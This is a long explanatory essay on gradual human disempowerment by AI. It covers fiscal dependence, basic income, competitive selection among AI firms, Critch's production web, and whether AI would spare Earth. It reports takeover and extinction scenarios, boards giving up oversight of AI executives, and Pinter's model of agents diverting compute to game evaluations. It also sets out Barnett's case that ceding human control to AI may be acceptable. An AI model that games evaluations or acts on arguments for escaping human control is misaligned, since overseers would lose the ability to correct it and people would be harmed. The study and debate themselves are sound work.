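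Rulers of oil states still have reasons to be generous. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. In late 1978, Iran's oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the Shah's revenue, and many of his soldiers deserted. He lost his throne a few months later. A ruler with automated oilfields and an automated army would not have faced strikes or desertions, so the record of oil states may understate the danger from AI. Norway's voters kept control of the oil money, but the country still needed them as workers, so Norway's example doesn't show that voters would keep control if they weren't needed.

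### The intelligence curse

In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies that get their income from AI will lose the incentive to invest in ordinary people, as many oil states have. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then automate their way up the hierarchy. Their remedies include stronger democratic institutions and AI tools that make people more productive, so that they stay useful for longer.

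*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a worst case in which elites have no material interest in the rest of the population. Feudal lords were brutal, but they needed peasants to grow their food and stewards to run their estates. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites shared wealth and power partly because strikes and riots would have stopped their factories. AI could remove that danger and also make protest harder. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China buy facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduce later protests.

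Tax revenue could shrink just as more people need support. In Carvalho's example, a family with a car factory sells cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners. The government taxes the profit, the wages and the purchases. The family then converts the factory to make robots, which grow its food and do its housework. Nobody buys or sells anything, so the government has nothing to tax.

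That level of self-sufficiency seems unlikely, because the robots would need chips and minerals that few families could produce. The family would also need land, which it can't hide or move abroad. Companies that can shift their profits to other countries are probably a larger threat to tax revenue. Carvalho thinks cheap AI that anyone could run would weaken the leading companies, but the elites could lose interest in everyone else either way.

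### Would anyone still be in charge?

Davidson accepts that states may stop serving most of their citizens. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding nearly all the power. He can't see how the presidents of the leading countries and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose control of AI systems that did what they wanted. These leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that outcomes in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

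Davidson also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI that governed better could give them more of what they want.

Kulveit replies that a few dozen people don't really control a state or a large corporation. The person nominally in charge is often more like its servant. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, its leaders may end up approving decisions they had no part in. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't notice that they were losing control and change the systems' goals. He also asks why an AI loyal to the state would neglect the state's formal duty to protect its people.

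The dispute is partly about what counts as solving alignment. Another co-author expects safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI. Leaders might then know how to build AI that serves them faithfully but not use it, for fear of losing to rivals who use unsafe AI. The co-author would still call the result misalignment, even though it would be caused by competition rather than a lack of technical knowledge.

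The answer would matter less to most people than to Davidson's presidents and executives. Someone who lived on a state payment could starve under an indifferent oligarchy as easily as under an indifferent machine. But oligarchs would at least be people, some of whom might be generous, and they would be so rich that generosity would cost them very little.

### How kings lost their power

Kulveit's example of the British king, in whose name the tax office still collects money, suggests that formal power can outlast real power.

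A reader of Davidson's essay objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne in 1688. The American colonies broke away by force, and French revolutionaries beheaded Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining power because they could see that the alternative was being overthrown. On this account, the history of kings looks more like a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others, than like a gradual loss of influence. Another reader added that medieval kings had never been as powerful as they claimed, since they ruled only as long as the great nobles tolerated them.

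Both accounts fit part of the record. After 1688, the process was mostly peaceful in Britain. No monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708 or dismissed a government since 1834. But this followed a civil war and a revolution, and each king knew that Parliament would win another conflict. People might likewise give way to AI systems without a fight if those systems became strong enough.

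Ideas also played a part. The best writers were mostly commoners, and many aristocrats came to agree with them. AI systems could gain influence in the same way if they produced most of what people read and watched. The first reader doubts this, because Louis XVI's court tolerated Voltaire's hostile opinions only because it had no equally witty writers on its own side. With AI, a group that paid for 1% of content might make it about as entertaining as the other 99%, and people could then choose the side they preferred.

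### Would people notice in time?

Davidson thinks a problem that develops slowly can wait, because people will understand it better once it has begun, they will have AI to help them, and if everyone is losing, everyone will want to stop it. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems could spend years researching the problem during the decline. They would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would be a more familiar kind of danger.

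Mowshowitz is less hopeful. He expects stopping people from using AI to be much harder than stopping companies from developing it, because every firm and country that holds back loses ground to those that don't. One of the paper's authors makes a similar point about executives. If a company does harm to keep up with its competitors, an executive who ends that harm may only cause its customers to switch to those competitors.

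Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, in several rival blocs, whose customers prefer AI that flatters them. People who warn that humanity is losing control seem to be attacking everyone else's way of life, and companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

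People would certainly notice if they became poor, but they might not notice beforehand that they were losing the means to prevent it. Duvenaud expects a long period in which most people live in comfort while the machine economy grows, with trouble starting only when land or energy becomes scarce. Davidson's plan to respond later depends on people still having the power to do so, and by then a strike would threaten nobody and a protest might achieve little.

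Duvenaud thinks protest could speed up the loss of political freedom. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and unlimited time, the state might not survive the kind of protests it tolerates today. It would also no longer need to let people move freely to get to work. He therefore expects governments of any party to restrict protest.

### Living on a share of capital income

People with neither wages nor property could still get richer if the state gave them part of the income from capital. For a tax on that income, shared out equally,

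payment per person = tax rate × taxable capital income / population

A payment to each person funded by a tax on capital income grows as fast as taxable capital income if the tax rate and population stay the same. Everyone's real income could therefore keep rising even if labour's share of income were zero.

The payment can fall even while capital income grows, if AI systems that pay no tax control more and more of that income. If capital income grows by 20% a year and the taxable fraction shrinks by 10% a year, the payment grows by 8% a year (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). If the taxable fraction instead shrinks by 20% a year, the payment falls by 4% a year (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96).

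A *universal basic income* is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. *Universal basic capital* gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital, for example through equal shares in a public fund. Growiec and colleagues find that either could greatly reduce inequality after full automation. With basic capital, people's income rises automatically as the capital stock grows. The law would have to bar people from selling their shares or buying other people's, or ownership would become concentrated again. A basic income leaves ownership as it is and rises with the capital stock only if the law ties it to capital income, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby against that link.

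The table shows how much a payment of $12,000 a year buys in necessities, at today's prices, under three rules. In every case, general prices rise by 2% a year, the price of necessities rises by 2% a year relative to other goods, and capital income grows by 10% a year after general inflation.

| Years from now | Fixed in dollars | Rises with general prices | Rises with capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
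| 0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 10 | $8,100 | $9,800 | $25,500 |
| 20 | $5,400 | $8,100 | $54,300 |
| 30 | $3,700 | $6,600 | $115,600 |

If survival costs $8,000 a year at today's prices, the fixed payment falls below that level after about ten years and the price-linked one after about twenty. A payment tied to the price of necessities would stay at $12,000. Its share of capital income would shrink every year, but the decline would be benign because the payment would still cover survival. Linking the payment to capital income would also let people share in the growth, though it could still fall short of survival costs if land became scarce enough for rents to rise faster than capital income.

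A fixed payment can quickly lose its value, as happened in Iran. In late 2010 the government began paying nearly every resident 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45, to make up for higher fuel prices. It left the amount unchanged for years, and by late 2020 the payment was worth less than $2 at the market exchange rate.

Voters reversed a milder decline in Britain, where pensioners are among the most likely to vote. In 1980 the government stopped raising the basic state pension in line with earnings and tied it to prices. Over about three decades the pension kept its purchasing power but fell from roughly a quarter of average earnings to a sixth. In 2010 a new government promised to raise it each year by earnings growth, inflation or 2.5%, whichever was highest.

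Even a payment tied to capital by law can be cut. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, under a formula based on the fund's earnings. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the dividend depends on a yearly decision by politicians. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, far less than the formula would have given. Because Alaskans didn't own shares in the fund, the state could cut their income without taking their property.

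Duvenaud warns that politics could become vicious if everyone lived on such payments. When people earn their own living, one person's success rarely harms another. If they all depend on a fixed budget, each group gains by arguing that some other group deserves less. He grants that they could also campaign together for a larger budget.

The history of voting rights suggests a reason to settle the matter early. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose work Carvalho draws on, argue that European elites extended the vote because people would not have believed a promise of redistribution. The elites could have broken such a promise once the danger of revolution had passed, but votes were harder to take back. Workers' leverage today may also be temporary, so a payment promised now could be worth less than shares that people already hold when their work is no longer needed.

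### What governments have done so far

No country had a permanent universal basic income by September 2026, according to Growiec and colleagues. The Marshall Islands perhaps came closest in late 2025, when it began paying resident citizens about $200 every three months. Trials elsewhere mostly found that people worked about as much as before and felt more secure, but trials can't show what happens when a whole country lives on the money.

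The United States has enacted a small version of basic capital. Under a July 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that track American companies. At a return of 10% a year, it would grow to about $5,600 by the time the child turns 18, less than half of one year's payment in the table. The children can generally spend the money once they are adults, so the accounts lack the ban on selling that Growiec and colleagues consider essential.

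Economists and AI researchers have proposed much larger schemes. Growiec and colleagues describe one in which big firms would hand over part of their stock-market value to a public fund that issued equal "supershares" to everyone. A firm's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so that it would gain nothing by moving its headquarters abroad. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) proposes that countries cap the number of robots and the amount of computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would have to buy the permits before building anything, so the charge would be harder to avoid than a tax on profits.

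Some of the proposed taxes would stop working when people needed them most. A tax on the use of AI models could raise money at first, but very little once software's share of income had shrunk towards zero, as Growiec and colleagues expect. Taxes on consumption would harm investment less during the transition, but they would fail if AI systems used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. Governments would then have to tax capital directly.

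## Competition among AI systems and what it leaves for humans

A tax that supports people leaves the companies that pay it with less to invest, so companies in countries without such a tax can grow faster. Some writers on AI conclude that competition would eventually remove everything that doesn't help AI systems grow, including support for humans. Whether that happens depends on how much the support costs, how long the economy can keep expanding, and whether fast-growing AI systems can take what slower ones own.

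### The arithmetic of selection

Biologists describe competition between types with the *replicator equation*:

yearly change in share = share × (group's growth rate − average growth rate)

Suppose two groups of AI companies each own half of all capital, which earns 10% a year. One group reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year. The other spends 1% of its income on humans and grows by 9.9%. Average growth is 9.95%, so the second group's share falls by about 0.025 percentage points in the first year. Its share keeps falling toward zero, but its spending on humans doubles about every seven years for as long as the growth lasts.

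The size of the loss depends on how far the economy grows, not on how quickly. If a group reinvests a fraction *s* of its income and its rivals reinvest everything, then by the time the rivals have grown by a factor of G, the group has grown by a factor of about

G^s

The table shows what happens to a group that starts with half of all capital.

| Growth of the rivals | Group spends 1% on humans | Group spends 10% | Group spends 50% |
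|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | share 48%, growth 930-fold | share 33%, growth 500-fold | share 3%, growth 32-fold |
| A millionfold | share 47%, growth 870,000-fold | share 20%, growth 250,000-fold | share 0.1%, growth 1,000-fold |
| A trillionfold | share 43%, growth 760-billion-fold | share 6%, growth 63-billion-fold | share 0.0001%, growth a millionfold |

Even after a trillionfold expansion, a group that spends 1% of its income on humans barely falls behind. A group that spends half its income on them becomes insignificant relative to its competitors, but it still ends up a million times richer than it began.

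Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a similar example in which someone saves 95% of their income while the average is 99%, and loses about half of their share by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. Under the formula, the loss is closer to a third, which helps Christiano's case. He adds that taxes usually move far more wealth than this from high savers to low savers, and that wars move even more.

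### When expansion stops

The Sun gives out about 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use. At 10% growth a year, an economy would need all of it after about 320 years. Further growth would have to come from better technology or other stars, and both may be slow.

Once total resources are fixed, a group has less whenever its share falls. If property is secure, a group that owns half and never sells can keep that half forever, because there is no growth for it to miss out on. The group is in danger if its rivals use what they save to buy or seize a little more each year.

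A rate of loss that was benign during the expansion becomes terminal once the total is fixed. Suppose the group's holdings again shrink by 0.1% a year relative to its rivals'. It owns 27% of the total after 1,000 years and less than 1% after 5,000. Suppose also that the total is the Sun's whole output and the group still devotes 1% of its income to humans. After about 29,000 years, that 1% falls below the roughly 800 gigawatts of food energy that eight billion people need. With a disadvantage of 1% a year, this takes 2,900 years, and with 10%, under 300.

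### Activities that competition could eliminate

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". A type of agent may lose its resources and die out, or it may become an ever smaller share of all agents without declining in number. Bostrom is concerned about *eudaemonic* agents, which are conscious and pursue some things, such as music, friendship and play, for their own sake.

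In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people copy their minds onto computers and outsource parts of their thinking. A copied mind might hire separate specialised modules for arithmetic, language and personal decisions. Minds that insist on doing everything themselves are like people who grow their own vegetables, and they lose out to more efficient ones. The result could be a rich and complex society in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers are conscious, but the only work that pays is constant drudgery.

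Bostrom presents both outcomes as reasons to doubt that evolution will keep producing things people value, not as predictions. One objection is that art and dancing may have evolved because they are costly signals of health or skill, and future minds might need such signals too. Bostrom answers that minds that reproduce by copying don't need courtship, and that an auditor could inspect their abilities directly, much as a bank already relies more on a customer's statements than on their watch.

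Less efficient minds would lose market share much faster as workers than as owners. Minds can be copied within days, so wages could fall to the running cost of the cheapest mind able to do the job. If that mind costs 100 a day, one that takes an hour off each day for music costs about 104 for the same amount of work. Without capital, the second mind loses about 4 a day and soon can't pay for its computer. If it lives off capital instead and spends an extra 4% of its income on music, its capital only grows a little more slowly.

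Bostrom gives several reasons why markets might not protect eudaemonic agents even if those agents owned capital. More powerful agents might rob them, openly or by influencing laws. Some eudaemonic agents might change their values or have offspring who don't share them, which would resemble the leakage from human capital. If a million people want such agents to exist in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay for it.

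A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, so selection would reappear between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a stable alliance. By the arithmetic above, a country that paid a small subsidy could last a very long time without a singleton, provided it could defend itself.

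### The production web

Competition might take control of companies away from people long before it threatened their means of support. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes how this could happen. Software that does managers' jobs spreads through every industry because companies without it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. People get very cheap goods, and workers leave with generous retirement packages.

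Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose ground to countries without them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

Critch also tells versions in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or in which banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business. These versions end the same way because the pressure to produce more remains. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the group and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Fixing a single company or AI system might therefore not change the outcome.

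Christiano asks why companies loyal to their shareholders would end up like this. A loyal company would also automate fully, trade efficiently and reinvest most of its profits, but it would hand over the proceeds when the shareholders wanted them. If food ran short, its AI would put as much effort into securing food as it had put into building factories.

Critch replies that loyalty comes in degrees. At first a board meets its AI chief executive regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. Every board wishes the others would keep their meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law may hinder. Critch adds that almost perfect alignment may not be enough, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation assumes that errors compound and nobody corrects them.

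Christiano considers an AI misaligned if it keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants, and he sees preventing this as the purpose of alignment research. Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, points out that a few leading powers control a large part of the world's economy, and even more of its AI and computing industries, and have regulated companies over much smaller dangers. He argues that if their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else, and would have strong reason to make a deal. Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom between two or more cultures that ends in human extinction at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

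Both sides agree that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run. They disagree about the early stages, when keeping humans in control may cost more than supporting them. If a company that waits for its board to decide grows by 40% a year and a rival that doesn't wait grows by 50%, the rival is twice as large after ten years and eight times as large after thirty. By then the slower company has grown 24,000-fold and its shareholders are very rich, but they may be unable to stop the rival from taking their wealth.

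### Can people copy the winning strategy?

Critch expects ruthless groups to spread partly because others who want influence will invest in them or imitate them. Christiano asks why ruthless groups would be better at gaining influence in the first place, since people who care about human welfare can also save, invest and wait.

This reply relies on what Christiano calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Christiano assumes that people with aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence. So if people start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with roughly 99% of the influence over the future.

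Under this assumption, people who care about human welfare can reinvest nearly everything during the race and do most of their spending on welfare afterward. But they have to survive until then, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts that this might require living in a sealed bunker and avoiding most outside ideas. Christiano also worries that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because they mistakenly think it's a good idea.

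In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai objects that the strategy-stealing assumption requires a zero-sum contest. In the post's example, player A gets 3 for winning, 2 if player B wins and 0 if a disaster makes both lose. B gets 3 for winning and 0 otherwise. A moves first and can surrender, wait, or gamble, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. If A waits, B has the same choices, and if both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

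B would gamble, because it expects 1.8 from gambling (0.6 × 3) and only 1.5 from waiting. A therefore expects just 1.2 from waiting (0.6 × 2). It expects 1.8 from gambling and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. Although A could make any move that B can, it can't copy B's indifference between disaster and defeat. Similarly, people who want humanity to survive can't credibly threaten to destroy the world, but an AI that doesn't care about survival perhaps could.

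Competition can also destroy what the competitors are fighting over. In another of Wei Dai's models, two players each own half of a galaxy and burn some of it to win a larger part of a second galaxy. If A burns *a* and B burns *b*, A ends up with

(0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

Each player does best by burning 0.25 of a galaxy, half of what it owns. Each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy, but would have had a whole one if they had split the prize peacefully. If ten equal players each do what is best for themselves, together they burn 90% of a galaxy to win one, and each still finishes with slightly more than it started with.

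Greenblatt doubts that colonising space would be so wasteful, because a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources might be enough to send probes everywhere at close to the speed of light. Another participant agrees that putting more resources into speed soon brings little advantage. Wei Dai responds that rivals could still gain by sending more ships, including warships.

### The cost of sparing the Earth

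Optimists often argue that a vast AI economy would leave people alone because they need so little. The Earth catches a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, equal to the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance. With the radius and the distance in kilometres, this is

6,400² / (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost nothing.

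Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, replies that a superintelligence wouldn't leave sunlight for humans just because it would lose little by doing so. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) compares asking for that sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send $77 to a stranger whose goals he doesn't share. Trade wouldn't help either, unless people could use the sunlight to make something worth more to the AI than what it could make with the same light.

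However, one reader estimates that Arnault has donated about $100 million, over a million times the sum in the example. Christiano has argued that AI systems might care slightly about humans, and Shulman broadly agrees. Since people already exist, a slight preference for not killing them might be enough to save them. Other readers answer that an AI might care too little to provide a protected habitat once it had started to take the Earth apart, or might care about something only loosely related to human welfare. It could preserve people as pets, or in conditions worse than death.

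The sacrifice an AI makes to keep humans alive also depends on which resources it has to leave unused. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun is valuable for its mass as well as its light, because the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with the energy locked in its matter. In its remaining five billion years or so, the Sun will radiate only about 0.03% of the energy locked in its mass. An AI that wanted the rest would have to leave nearly all of it unused to keep the Sun shining naturally. It could instead take the Sun apart and light the Earth artificially, which would again take about one part in two billion of the Sun's present output. Feeding people directly would take far less, since their bodies need only about five millionths of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

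These fractions describe an economy that has spread through the solar system. While AI industry is still confined to the Earth, people and their farms take up a large part of the land it could use. An AI system's reason to remove people would therefore be strongest early on, when the gain would be large compared with everything else it owned.

Some of Yudkowsky's critics base their arguments on AI systems' interest in stable law and on the resources that fighting would consume. One reader argues that fighting people for their atoms would probably use more resources than it gained, since the same materials are abundant elsewhere. Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before anyone fought back. The reader expects such technology to arrive gradually, leaving time to build defences.

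### Do markets discipline disloyal AI?

Christiano's argument assumes that companies' AI systems do what their owners want. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) whether markets would restrain systems that don't. In Pinter's model, a company gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent uses part of it for productive work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The agent values both the company's profit and its own score on that task. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

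Prices partly discipline the agents. When they divert more capacity, less useful AI remains to work alongside people, so companies want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper workers and scarcer AI services make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to stop diverting. The agents stop where

*m* × extra profit from useful work = extra score from diversion

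Here *m* is the fraction of profit that owners expect to keep. It is below one because diversion can cause a disaster that hits every company. Pinter cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of AI agents harming outside firms. If total diversion is X and a disaster destroys a fraction *d* of output, then

chance of disaster = 1 − e^(−ξX)

*m* = 1 − *d* × chance of disaster

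where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. A disaster wipes out profits but not the agent's score. The more likely a disaster becomes, the less useful work is worth to the agent and the more capacity it diverts. The same economy can therefore settle into a good state or a bad one, depending on what agents expect each other to do.

In one of Pinter's examples, a disaster destroys 99% of output. In the good state, agents divert about 3% of capacity, which by the model's formulas gives about a 14% chance of disaster. People can then expect to consume about 86% of what the economy would produce without any diversion. In the bad state, agents divert about 87% of capacity, the chance of disaster is about 99%, and expected consumption falls to less than 2% of that output. A third possible state, in which agents divert 35%, is unstable.

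Companies may also build too much AI, because each ignores the risk that its own agents add for others. A small coordinated cut in capacity can then make people better off. So can moving some money from capacity to checking what the agents do. With two industries, the result can reverse. More AI in one industry can raise the price of the second industry's product, so agents in that second industry do more useful work and total diversion falls. A tax on AI capacity could therefore help in one industry and do harm in another.

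The percentages in the example are illustrative. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates gave a single state with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence, because the estimates were guesses about systems like the models themselves.

Pinter's basic model is more favourable to people than the production web. Production always needs human workers, so falling wages can help discipline the agents. People receive all wages and profits, and the agents own nothing, so a disloyal agent can waste its owner's computers but can't save what it takes and outgrow the loyal ones. The agents' goals are also fixed, so selection can't favour the most disloyal ones. Pinter contrasts this with work by Ely and Szentes (2025), who model AI as software that spreads under natural selection, and by Chassang (2026), who studies whether alignment survives in a population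 of interacting agents.

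## Whether a smaller share is itself a loss

Suppose AI systems never rob anyone, and every person's real income grows by 3% a year forever while the economy grows by 10%. After a century, people are 19 times richer, but their share of the economy is about 1/700 of what it was. The decline is benign because nobody gets closer to the survival floor. People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether anything of value has been lost.

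Some people value a large share as protection, because votes, property and bargaining power help them defend their income. The example excludes this concern by assuming that income never falls. Others care about who directs the future, since whoever controls most of the resources decides how they are used. Others care about fairness between groups, which could justify either a smaller or a larger human share.

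### Goods that depend on rank

Growth can't give everyone more of everything. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described *positional goods*, which depend on a person's rank rather than the amount they have. Examples are a house with the best view, a top job, or a degree that impresses employers because few people have one. Hirsch compared the pursuit of such goods to a crowd standing on tiptoe, in which nobody sees better.

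Suppose ten plots of land overlook a lake and go to the ten highest bidders. Maria earns 100 and would pay up to 30 for a plot. The eleventh-highest bidder would pay 27, so Maria gets a plot for slightly more. Years later her real income has tripled to 300 and she would pay up to 90. But ten AI companies now want the lake's water for cooling and offer 300 for each plot. Maria can buy three times as much of most things, but she can no longer afford to live by the lake.

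Maria may still be better off by her own preferences. If she would have paid at most 30 for a plot, having a plot and 70 to spend was worth about as much to her as having 100 and no plot. She now has 300 and no plot. This reasoning fails for things that people wouldn't sell at any price. Maria's income limits what she can offer for a plot, but if her family had lived there for generations, she might have refused any sum to leave.

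Status is also positional. In *Is More Always Better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked people to choose between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000, with prices the same. About half chose the lower income. But people mostly compare themselves with other people. Chess players still care about their human rankings, even though computers beat them all. If every human income grew at the same rate, nobody's rank among humans would change, however rich the AI systems became.

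The deciding vote is different, because AI systems could compete for it directly. A family that sells shares in its company until its stake falls from 90% to 51% can still win every vote. If it sells another two percentage points, the other shareholders could outvote it every time.

A small group can still decide a vote if the other voters disagree among themselves. Suppose people cast 200 votes as a bloc, while 10,000 AI systems vote independently, each as if tossing a coin. The people hold 2% of the votes but decide the result about 95% of the time, because the AI systems usually split almost evenly. If the AI systems are copies of one model and all vote the same way, the people's votes never change the result.

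### Humanity's potential

Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential. They have in mind an economy that mostly serves AI operations, such as vast calculations for purposes that mean nothing to humans. In such an economy, humanity could no longer choose how resources are used, even if life never became worse than it is today.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which means getting locked into a bad set of futures. Humanity could die out, civilisation could collapse for good, or civilisation could survive in a terrible form with little or no value.

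A world where people keep getting richer doesn't obviously fit that last description. It looks like a catastrophe only in comparison with what people could have had. If people end up 1,000 times richer than today but would have been a billion times richer had they kept control, they have a millionth of the wealth that was possible.

How much value people have lost depends on how they would have used the extra wealth. If each tenfold increase in wealth adds equally to a person's well-being, a thousandfold increase gives people a third of the gain they would have had from a billionfold increase (three tenfold steps instead of nine). If they would instead have used the extra wealth to support a million times as many equally happy lives, and all those lives count, they get only a millionth of the possible value.

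The loss also has to be permanent. People who could take back control whenever they liked would have lost little potential. Intermediate cases depend on whether an existential catastrophe is defined by lost potential or by lost expected value, a question Greaves discusses in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. If people kept a 1% chance of regaining control, for example, a good future would still be possible but unlikely.

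Ord's definition isn't limited to *Homo sapiens*, either. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as writing that the focus on humanity is not meant to exclude animals or humanity's successors. Ord singles out humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. Ord would count any new kinds of moral agents that people create as part of "humanity", according to *Are existential risks just about humanity*. So a loss of human control destroys humanity's potential, in Ord's sense, only if the AI systems that take over are not moral agents or would waste what they control.

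### If AI systems matter morally

Matthew Barnett, who warned that wages could fall below subsistence, doubts that AI systems would waste the share that people lose. He thinks a peaceful loss of human power could be acceptable or even good. By "peaceful" he means that people's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making shrinks, but AI systems don't impoverish them, make the planet uninhabitable or take away all their rights.

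He compares humanity to the aristocrats who lost their dominance during the Industrial Revolution, though some grew richer by investing in industry. Few people now regret the change, because commoners gained from it and their lives matter too.

Barnett holds that what a mind is made of should not determine its rights. Parents let their children grow up, gain legal freedoms and perhaps become powerful, so he sees no moral reason to refuse the same to an AI system with a comparable mind. He also asks us to imagine genetically engineered people whose parents designed them to serve and "corrected" their own wishes. Most of us would be horrified, but he thinks AI researchers often aim for something similar when they align AI systems with human preferences.

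One reply is that children usually grow up to want things of value, while an AI system might want only to calculate digits of pi. Barnett expects advanced AI systems to have rich and varied goals. He also thinks they may well be conscious, partly because consciousness seems widespread among animals and so probably does something useful. The evidence from animals is fairly weak, since they have nervous systems and a long evolutionary history in common, and machines may produce similar behaviour in another way. But Barnett leans towards *preference utilitarianism*, the view that satisfying preferences is what matters, so for him an AI system could matter even if it felt neither pleasure nor pain.

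He accepts that people should give AI systems freedoms cautiously, because they have far more experience with children than with AI.

One reader asked whether Barnett was surrendering in advance to whoever takes over and, if so, whether the reader could have all of Barnett's belongings. Anyone who adjusts their values to suit the winner will approve of every outcome, but the charge isn't quite fair to Barnett, who would judge AI systems by their minds and conduct, not by their success. The same reader's stronger point was that caring about AI systems doesn't guarantee that they will care about us. Another reader mentioned how humans treat farm animals.

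The comparison with aristocrats also has a weakness. Commoners already existed, so keeping them poor would have harmed them. Most of the AI systems in Barnett's future don't exist yet, so never building them would harm nobody unless failing to create a good life is itself a loss, which philosophers disagree about.

Fairness between groups is also hard to define when one group can copy itself. With eight billion people and eight trillion AI systems, equal shares would leave people with 0.1% of all income. If the economy were 10,000 times its present size, the average person would still be ten times richer than today, so a tiny human share could be fair and comfortable. But under a rule of equal shares, a company could claim most of the world's income by making more copies. One of Barnett's critics points out that a government could not promise every AI system a minimum income without also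 controlling how many AI systems people created.

### Facts and values

Some of these disputes are factual, and evidence could show whether people with a negligible share can protect their income, whether they can take back control, and what AI systems would do with the resources. Whether AI systems have experiences is also a factual question, though there is no agreed test for it. Other disputes are moral, such as whose well-being counts and whether self-government is worth having for its own sake.

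The table shows what people lose in the opening example, compared with a future in which they kept control of an economy of the same size.

| What matters | AI systems lead lives of value | AI systems feel and want nothing that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being only | Some wealth, which may add little to already rich lives | The same |
| Everyone's well-being equally | Perhaps nothing | Most of the good the resources could have done |
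| Human self-government | Control over their future | The same |

Learning whether AI systems have experiences would change the answer only in the middle row. Someone who holds the view in the bottom row might object to losing control even if the AI systems were happy, generous and wise. But if self-government is valuable for every capable mind, people who insist on keeping control have to explain why they may deny self-government to AI systems.

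### The dispute of November 2026

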